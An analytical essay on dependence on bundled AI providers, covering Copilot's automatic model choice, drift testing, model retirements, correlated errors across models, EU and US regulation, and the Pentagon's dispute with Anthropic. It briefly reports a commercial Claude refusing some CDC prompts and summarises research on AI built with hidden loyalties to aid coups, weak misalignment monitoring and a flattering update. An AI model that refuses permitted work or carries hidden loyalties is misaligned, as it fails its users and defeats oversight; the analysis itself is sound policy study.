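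Staff can avoid this by choosing a model by name. PowerPoint has let them do so since the spring, according to Microsoft's *Choose your AI model when editing presentations in PowerPoint*, and Office Watch recommends it for important or repeated work. The default is "Auto", which lets Microsoft's software choose. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, describes Auto as balancing quality, speed and cost. A customer who pays by usage benefits from a cheaper model, but under a flat monthly licence the saving goes to Microsoft.

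Microsoft can also change the list of model names. In the summer of 2026, users found that Copilot's menu no longer showed model versions and instead offered "Auto", "Quick Response" and "Think Deeper", according to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*. Most people probably found that easier to understand. By November, Spataro was telling customers that employees could manually choose OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, within their employer's policies.

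Under the three tests, Microsoft can change the model on its own. Customers can refuse some suppliers but can't keep a particular model, and leaving means replacing the assistant. Microsoft therefore has downstream control over the choice of model, subject to a partial customer veto. Customers have no veto over the assistant's prompt, its filters or how it selects material, short of switching it off.

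### Finding a change nobody announced

Customers can object to a change in a model only if they notice it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this problem, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Critics replied, correctly, that the models' behavior had changed more than their ability had declined, but such a change could still break a firm's software if it was written to accept only bare code.

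Researchers have since turned the comparison into statistical tests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The tester sends a fixed list of prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and measures how far the two sets differ. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that host Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the model Meta had published. A host might have caused such a difference by compressing the weights to save money.

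A customer using a closed model has no trusted copy to check it against, so they have to save answers now and compare them with later ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for services that report the probability the model gave to each token. Requesting a single token repeatedly and averaging those probabilities was enough to detect a model that had received one extra step of training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

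Both methods need a fairly cooperative provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) showed that tests on text alone have difficulty detecting slight changes to a model, or the substitution of another model for only some requests. Auto substitutes models for some requests by design. Copilot also gives users text without probabilities, and its answers depend on the files it retrieves, so an organisation needs a dummy account with documents that never change to test it.

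None of these tests would show the organisation whether the change matters. Suppose a council cares about summaries that leave out a lone objection, and the old model left one out in 10% of meetings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the council needs about 200 summaries from before the change and 200 from after. At three minutes per summary, that is ten hours of reading per batch. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take more than 1,100 summaries, or 57 hours of reading, per batch. A council that ran the test every week would also get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Another AI model could do the reading, but somebody would then have to check that this second model hadn't changed.

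Providers can also fail to notice changes in the AI they serve. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. In the worst hour, one of them misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. The bugs did not alter the model weights, so pinning a model version did not protect customers from them.

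OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026 and gave customers who kept their tests there nearly six months to move to another tool. Customers are probably better off checking a provider's models with a tool that the provider doesn't run.

### Do reputation and competition keep providers in line?

All three chatbot cases include a reversal. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in days and brought GPT-4o back within a week of removing it. xAI undid each change to Grok once people noticed. A defender of the present arrangement can argue that this is how markets should work, because customers complain, rivals are ready to take them in, and the provider gives way much faster than any regulator could have made it. Owners of software suites also give way. In 2024 Microsoft planned to ship Windows with Recall, a feature that regularly takes screenshots, on by default. After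 security researchers objected, it delayed the launch and made the feature opt-in.

This is good evidence that providers respond to loud public complaint, but the conditions favoured the users. The changes were obvious and embarrassing, and people could leave a free chatbot at no cost. An administrator whose Outlook summaries have become slightly blander since June has no screenshot to post and probably hasn't noticed the change. If the organisation would also have to pay £200 per person to leave, its threat to do so is not very convincing.

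In the sycophancy case, users who tried the update liked it, and their ratings had helped to produce it. Competition for users pushed OpenAI towards the harmful version. The embarrassment that followed and its own staff's judgement led it to reverse the update. A provider that competes for approval will correct changes people dislike, but may be slow to correct harmful changes they enjoy.

Reversals also protect majorities better than minorities. The people who wanted GPT-4o had it back for six months, then lost it once few of them were left. The 500 Welsh speakers in the earlier example would also be a small minority in an organisation of 10,000, and their employer would have little influence as one customer among millions. The pressure that leads providers to reverse changes also did not prevent Grok's third incident, which came two months after xAI had promised to tighten its controls.

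So public pressure limits premise 4 but does not refute it. Pressure works best against obvious changes to consumer products, while the premise is about changes to work software that customers may never see.

### Pinning and notice

Pinning a model version helps a customer more than complaining does. A developer who uses OpenAI's API can pin any model that has a dated version, but some models have none. A user of the OpenAI community forum noted that the models OpenAI tunes for ChatGPT had no dated versions and behaved inconsistently.

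OpenAI is retiring its models sooner after release. Its published dates imply that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted 40 months, and that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will last 29, GPT-4.1 21 and GPT-5 16. All four were leading models when released, so the decline does not come from comparing major models with minor ones. An organisation that spends £48,000 each time it replaces the model behind its automated tasks, as in the earlier example, pays £14,400 a year if it replaces the model every 40 months and £36,000 a year if it does so every 16.

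A pinned customer also relies on the provider to keep its promises about notice. As of August 2026, OpenAI's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance required less. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both would leave the API three months later, on 14 January 2027. It listed no safety or compliance reason, and the six-month promise was still on the list in November. A customer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the notice fell short, and by mid-November the thread had 200 views and no replies.

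OpenAI's record is the most useful evidence available about commitments of this kind. It kept its promise for GPT-5 and o3, which got exactly six months' notice, but broke it for models that many businesses had built on, and customers had no evident remedy. Three months' notice may well be enough to replace a model, but a hospital that had planned its clinical safety review around six would have reason to feel cheated.

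The replacement a provider recommends can also change. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, so a customer that had begun testing early had to decide whether to start again. Notices can also confuse people. When OpenAI retired models from ChatGPT in February, Patel (2026) asked in a Microsoft forum post, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether the same date applied to the copies on Microsoft's cloud, so as to switch "before my prod goes down".

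Products built on models offer much less. ChatGPT's enterprise customers move to the newest models automatically, though OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps some older models available for a limited time. GitHub is removing ten models from Copilot between 16 November and 18 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026). The replacements are enabled automatically unless a customer's administrators have turned automatic enabling off. Those administrators have to enable the replacements manually.

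Microsoft lets developers on Azure keep a deployment on one model version until that version is retired, but Microsoft 365 Copilot has no equivalent option. The difference is partly technical. An Azure customer pins only a model, while a Copilot customer would also have to pin a prompt, a search system and connections to Office programs that change every week. Keeping several combinations running would cost money, and an old one might contain a security hole that Microsoft had already closed in the new one.

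But for years Microsoft let businesses take new features in Word and Excel twice a year instead of every month, with security fixes in between, though customers on the slower schedule did not meet its requirements for Copilot. Microsoft could offer a similar choice for Copilot, such as a version that keeps the same model and prompt for six months but still receives urgent fixes. Customers would then have time to run the council's test before a change instead of after it, though they could not refuse the change permanently. Since replacing an assistant can take longer than six months, Microsoft would still have downstream control in the sense defined here, but it would be less likely to use that control by accident.

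## What shared dependence does to safety

Any provider will sometimes release a bad update by accident. If most organisations depend on one provider, they all get it at the same time. The average harm may be no greater than with many providers, although some argue that this shared dependence makes AI less safe.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to summarise patients' records, and each provider's update has a 1% chance of a serious fault. The real rate is probably lower, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple. If one provider serves every hospital, there is a 1% chance that a fault affects all 1,000 at once. If ten independent providers serve 100 hospitals each, the chance that at least one provider fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. The expected number of hospitals affected is 10 in both cases, but with ten providers, failures are nearly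 ten times as common and affect about a tenth as many hospitals.

One total failure does more harm than ten failures a tenth of the size. When a few hospitals lose their systems, ambulances can go elsewhere and neighbours can lend staff. Suppose the health service can cope with up to 200 hospitals down. With a single provider, an update would exceed that limit once in every 100 rounds. With ten providers, at least three would have to fail in the same round, and the chance of that is about one in 9,000.

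Hospitals unaffected by a fault also make it easier to spot. A doctor whose summaries leave out allergies may become suspicious if a colleague across town gets summaries that include them. If every hospital has the same fault, the omission can seem normal.

### The CrowdStrike update

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows computers a file meant to help detect new attack techniques. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let faulty data through, and the computers crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was live for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The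 damage was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services.

Customers who delayed updates were no safer in the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, because they could stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program itself but not on the files that defined what it looked for. An organisation that pins a model while its provider keeps updating the filters around it has the same gap.

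Withdrawing the file did not help machines that had already crashed, because somebody had to repair each one by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by checking which of their internet services stopped responding. It found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Because the measurements were made from outside the hospitals, they could not show how often staff found a way around the problem.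 All the hospitals used Epic's record system, but two-thirds showed no disruption, presumably because most of those used other security software.

An AI fault on this scale would probably be easier to repair, since the provider can restore the old version on its own computers. But it might be much harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a summary that leaves out one drug looks like any other summary. OpenAI took days to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, even though users could see the flattery.

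Bundling also creates the risk that one fault can disable several of an organisation's tools. On 12 November 2026 a hidden defect in Windows made servers that handle Microsoft's email traffic stop responding. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect appeared when planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic onto those servers and the North American peak coincided. The outage interrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Employees who would normally have used email when Copilot failed, or Copilot when email failed, could rely on neither. A rival's assistant would have kept running, but it could not have read messages from a mailbox that was down.

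### How independent rival models are

The example assumed that the ten providers' faults are independent. Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, gives reason to doubt this.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if the algorithm doesn't fail. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own human ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, but if both choose it, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's next choice. An independent ranking would have given that firm another chance to find a good candidate. For some levels of accuracy, both firms end up worse off than if they had both relied on people.

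This result depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, so it does not apply to hospitals that summarise their own patients' records, since they are not competing for anything. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in a related model and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

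For hospitals, it matters more whether different systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would mean that all three fail the same person 0.1% of the time. If all three actually do so 1% of the time, the ratio is ten. The researchers found that training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task, so ten assistants built on one model will not necessarily make the same mistakes.

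Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but the most accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

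The same researchers simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for any of the jobs, since the firms all used the same job description.

Later studies looked at larger groups of models and at models that check each other:

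- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same maths problems. Every model failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% that the links between pairs of models would predict. The estimate rests on only 17 problems.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. "Wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and on some items those people were themselves divided.
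- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much it helps to have a second company's model check the first. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

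*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. In one test, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, both would accept the same false claim 4.2% and 3.3% of the time, respectively. Using a model from another family therefore helps, but far less than independence would. The models in that test made more errors than the assumed 10%, and both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. Mixing families showed no benefit under a second method of reading the models' judgements.

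These studies measure weaknesses that models share, probably because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. They do not measure faults introduced by one company's update. Using several providers protects hospitals well against a bad update, but much less well against a drug interaction that every model misunderstands. If a tenth of the serious faults in the original example come from shared weaknesses that appear everywhere at once, the chance of total failure is 0.1% with ten providers, compared with 1% with one, and adding an eleventh would barely lower it.

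### The case for one strong provider

A defender of concentration can object that this arithmetic assumes the ten providers are as careful as the single one. Testing AI has large fixed costs, which a firm with 1,000 hospitals can spread more widely than a firm with 100. Suppose the smaller firms can afford less testing, and 3% of their updates fail. The expected number of hospitals affected rises from 10 to 30, and the chance that at least one provider fails in each round is 26%. The ten providers are then worse on average unless a hospital's failure does more than three times as much harm when every other hospital has failed too. That may be true for emergency care, but it is unlikely for meeting summaries.

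A large provider can also correct a fault for everyone at once. If 1,000 hospitals ran their own copies of an open model with a dangerous flaw, some would never replace it, and attackers could exploit the flaw for as long as anyone ran the model.

Misuse is also easier to detect when many customers share one provider. Criminals who spread their work over many accounts may look harmless to each customer, but the provider can see the pattern. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. No victim could have seen the whole operation from its own records. If the criminal had divided the work among ten providers, each might have seen too little to act on, though providers can share warnings.

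These are good reasons to think a large provider could be safer, but they do not show that it will choose to be, and having captive customers weakens its incentive. CrowdStrike was a leading firm in its field and still sent the file to all its customers at once, without trying it on a small group first. In the following quarter it kept about 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers. Some stayed because they thought the product was good, and others because CrowdStrike gave them extra services to make up for the outage. The outage cost CrowdStrike little compared with what it cost its customers.

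A single provider can get much of the benefit of diversity by releasing updates in stages. If it sends each update to 10 of the 1,000 hospitals first, and this trial catches nine in ten serious faults, the chance of total failure falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same as with ten providers that share a tenth of their faults. The expected number of hospitals affected falls from 10 to about 1. For faults that people notice quickly, staged release therefore does more good than splitting the market, and it is much easier to arrange. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release the files in stages and to let customers choose when and where to install them.

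Staged release is much less effective against faults that are hard to see. Ten hospitals would have to read many summaries to find out that a new model omits slightly more than the old one. Urgent security fixes also can't wait for a long trial, which is why CrowdStrike had been sending those files out so quickly.

### When somebody means harm

Accidental faults happen at random, but someone who wants to misuse a provider's control can choose the time and the target, and will prefer the provider with the most customers. Staged release offers no protection if the people running the trial want the harmful change.

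Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the most serious version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They point out that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, and a leader who expects refusals may never try to seize power. If AI could do their work, the leader would no longer need their consent.

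They identify three things that could make a coup easier:

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law.
- Somebody could build hidden loyalties into AI, so that it behaves normally until its secret master needs it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

They think the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

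The danger from concentrated control over AI comes mainly from its use in armies, police forces and governments, and from the concentration of the best models in a few projects. Most of that danger would exist without tied office software. Shared dependence matters because it could put one firm's AI in many institutions at the same time. If a single provider's agents handled email, payments and staff rotas for ministries, courts and newspapers, whoever controlled those agents could slow down or mislead the institutions that might otherwise resist. The agents would need much broader permissions than today's assistants usually have. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would limit what anyone could gain by taking control of one.

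Having several providers also means more places where a plot could start, more staff with access to models and probably more firms with weak security. The case for diversity depends on each provider being able to do less harm. That case is strong for a coup, which might fail if a third of the institutions kept working normally. It is weak for a single act, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because one badly guarded model is enough.

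The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 was a small-scale misuse of this kind, and it was so crude that users noticed it almost immediately. A subtler edit, such as one that made Grok slightly less likely to mention one side's arguments, could have gone unnoticed for months.

A government can also use a provider's control without breaking any law. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court itself. The court later chose to switch to a German open-source office suite. The case involved email rather than AI, but a government that can make a company withdraw an account could try to make it withdraw an AI agent or change what the agent does.

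Buying from several providers does not protect a customer from a government that has authority over all of them. A European ministry that uses Microsoft, Google and Anthropic has three suppliers with different engineers and updates, but a single order from Washington could reach all three. To be independent of Washington, the ministry would need a supplier outside US jurisdiction or an open model on its own computers.

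### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions without anybody seizing it. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work and cooperation. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to take people's wishes into account. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for instance, could become less responsive to voters, like some oil-rich states that depend little on their citizens' taxes.

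The process could feed on itself without any single step looking alarming. Companies that needed workers less would have more money and more reason to lobby for rules that suit them, and governments that needed voters less would be less likely to refuse.

The argument is weak where it assumes that people would lose influence as they lost economic importance. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence because they vote. People could also use AI to follow what their governments do and to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting rights depend on institutions that need people's cooperation. That worry is reasonable, but nobody can test it yet because there is no economy in which AI does most of the work.

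This process can happen without concentration, and competition may even speed it up. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that does not, however many AI providers there are. Lock-in matters more than concentration because it makes the process harder to reverse. A council that has let AI agents run its benefits office for ten years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to do the work without them.

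### How much of this comes from tying

Some shared dependence would exist even without tying. CrowdStrike's customers had chosen Falcon, and a product can be popular enough to cause a national outage without any tie. Few firms can afford to train a leading model, either. The OECD counts eight developers offering the best performance for the price, which suggests that buyers have real choice but not many suppliers.

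Suppose only three firms can make a good assistant for the 1,000 hospitals. If hospitals choose freely, 40% use one firm's assistant and 30% use each of the others'. If one of the firms also owns software that hospitals can't do without and ties its assistant to it, its share rises to 80%, and the others have 10% each. The expected number of hospitals affected by a round of updates is still 10. But the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from that average, is about 32 hospitals with ten equal providers, 58 with the three freely chosen firms and 81 with the tie. The shortage of capable firms accounts here for slightly more than half of the increase from 32 to 81, and the tie accounts for the rest. The shares are invented, and a tie that moved few customers would matter much less.

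| Danger | What ending ties would do | What more capable developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update to one assistant | Spread customers over more assistants | Add alternatives, though customers must still be able to reach them |
| An outage of the whole suite | Leave a rival assistant running, without the suite's files | Very little |
| Mistakes that all models share | Almost nothing | Little, unless the new firms train models differently |
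| Misuse by a provider or insider | Reduce the number of organisations one firm can reach | Reduce it further, but add firms that need guarding |
| An order from a government | Nothing, if the alternatives are in the same country | A great deal, if some are elsewhere |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Almost nothing | Little, and competition might speed it up |

There are no good public figures to replace the invented ones. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, treats dependence on outside suppliers and the concentration of those suppliers as key weaknesses in finance's use of AI. It also finds that this dependence is particularly hard to monitor, partly because data is limited. Banks are among the most closely supervised companies in the world, so regulators probably know even less about how much hospitals and councils depend on AI suppliers.

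The effect of ties also differs between the layers of an AI product. A fault in one of the models behind Copilot may affect only some requests, but a fault in Microsoft's own software could affect them all, and using models from more developers would do little about that. A wider choice of assistants would help, provided they had adequate access to the suite's files.

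## Who can oversee a provider that customers cannot easily leave

A wider choice of assistants would take years to arrive, and until then many organisations will keep using AI from a provider that would be expensive to leave. Somebody has to notice when that provider makes a bad change and get it corrected. Part of the argument's conclusion is that dependence makes this harder for customers and the authorities that might act on their behalf.

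### What an overseer needs

To oversee an AI provider, a customer or an authority needs information about what the AI does, the power to demand changes, and a credible threat to stop using it. For example, a food inspector can enter a kitchen, order the owner to clean it, and close the restaurant if he refuses, because the diners can eat elsewhere. If the restaurant were the only place in town to get a meal, closing it would hurt the diners more than the owner, so he could put off cleaning the kitchen.

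Dependence weakens a customer's threat to leave. The organisation in the earlier example would accept changes costing it up to £67 per person a year, so it could not credibly threaten to leave over anything smaller.

Dependence has a weaker effect on what a customer can find out. A supplier bidding for a contract will answer a long questionnaire about its product, and it has less reason to answer the next one once the customer's files, permissions and staff habits are tied to that product. But a large provider is always bidding for other contracts, and it usually publishes the same security reports for everyone. Much of what a customer can't find out about Copilot, such as why Auto chose a particular model, was also unavailable before it signed. Providers have their own reasons for keeping this information private, and a captive customer has little to offer in exchange for it.

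Customers' dependence on a provider does little to weaken the power to demand changes, because that power comes from law or contract. A regulator can fine a provider just as easily when its customers cannot leave, and a large enough fine can put the same pressure on it as customers threatening to leave. Dependence mainly makes it harder for a regulator to use its strongest order, taking a system off the market, because that would also harm hospitals and councils that have no replacement.

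### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides these tasks among the companies involved. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or judge creditworthiness. The EU had planned to apply those duties from 2 August 2026 but postponed them when it amended the Act that year.

| Who | Main duties | From when |
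|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform firms that build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess serious risks and report incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test it, write instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |
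| Customer organisation using a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and suspend use if it appears dangerous | As for the provider |
| Firm that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to a high-risk use | Take on the provider's duties | As for the provider |

If a Dutch city uses AI to rank benefit claims, the officials who oversee it must understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to overrule it. They learn about its limits largely from the provider's instructions, which must cover its accuracy, the circumstances in which it fails, and any groups it is known to serve worse. If the provider tested it on very few people over 70, officials will see nothing on their screens to tell them that it misjudges this group.

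The Act also requires the city to stop using the system, at least for a time, if the city has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. A city that no longer employs anyone who can assess claims by hand could obey only by leaving the claims unassessed.

OpenAI and Anthropic must describe their models' abilities and limits to firms that build on them. When Microsoft puts a new model into Copilot, it receives these documents, and its customers get only what it passes on. A provider that substantially changes a high-risk system must assess it again, unless it planned the changes and described them in the original assessment. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and benefits, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

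A customer that adapts a general assistant can take on legal duties without getting the documents it needs to meet them. If a personnel manager sets up an office assistant to rank job applicants, the employer may become the provider in law and have to document a system it did not build. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, but not if it clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exemption has a fair purpose, since no supplier can prepare paperwork for every use its customers think up, and a careful employer can see from the warning that it should buy a specialised product instead.

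The company with the missed meeting gets little from any of this, because summarising a meeting is not normally a high-risk use.

### How supervisors treat banks' suppliers

European financial supervisors already deal with suppliers that a whole industry depends on. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must give the authorities a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The authorities used these registers to identify the suppliers the industry could least do without, and in November 2025 they designated nineteen as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

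A supervisor can demand documents from a designated firm and inspect its premises. If the firm refuses, the supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a firm with annual sales of €200 billion, that is about €5.5 million a day, or nearly €1 billion over six months. The supervisor has much less power to make the firm change. It issues recommendations, which the firm may decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

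Banks could not obey such an order if they had no way to leave the supplier, so DORA requires a bank that relies on a supplier for an important function to write and test an exit plan. The contract must also oblige the supplier to keep the service running during the move. A bank can't fully test leaving Microsoft without leaving it, and some of these plans are probably thin. But to write even a thin plan, somebody has to find out which functions would stop. Councils generally have no equivalent duty for their AI.

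In the UK, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then set rules for those suppliers, investigate them and give them orders. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee was pressing it to start. British supervisors also expect banks to keep exit plans for important outsourced services, including plans for a sudden exit when a supplier fails.

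DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to include a model that a bank uses through an API, and supervisors can examine the AI that Microsoft, Google and Amazon provide because those firms are designated. The first list of designated firms included no company whose main business is developing AI models, though OpenAI or Anthropic could be added if enough banks came to depend on them directly.

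The supervisors mostly check whether a service is secure and available. They would hardly care about an update that made Copilot summarise loan files less accurately but kept it running. British supervisors come closer to addressing that problem in their model risk principles, where they expect banks to check the models they buy as carefully as the ones they build. A bank can test a bought model's answers, but it can't learn what changed in the latest version unless the supplier tells it.

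### What developers must disclose

Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful AI models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires these reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028.

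These laws are about catastrophes. California's covers risks such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It probably would not cover an update that made every hospital's summaries slightly worse, and none of the three laws gives a customer the right to refuse an update.

A review published in October 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gave some idea of what an auditor might be able to establish. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of their safeguards and training. The main reason will stop applying as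 the models improve.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk. If they would not have, Anthropic could have written much the same report about a more dangerous model. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access, since a developer that showed METR nothing would have escaped this criticism. But METR has no legal power to make a company cooperate, and a hospital deciding whether to trust an assistant has far less access than METR had.

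### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's

The American military was a much stronger customer than any hospital. Claude became the first large language model on its classified networks in late 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The military used a dedicated version called Claude Gov. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

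Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically. According to its own evidence, which the government did not rebut, it could not see the military's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down. To change the model, it had to supply a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before approving it for use. The Pentagon could therefore keep a fixed version and refuse the next, which a Copilot customer can't do. By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which in 2025 refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

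In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

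Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports the Pentagon's position that once the military has bought a tool, the military's own standards and procedures govern its use. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. If that is accurate, it is the government's strongest point, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's answer during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects on similar grounds to a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeping control over lawful military uses.

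On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the limits. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

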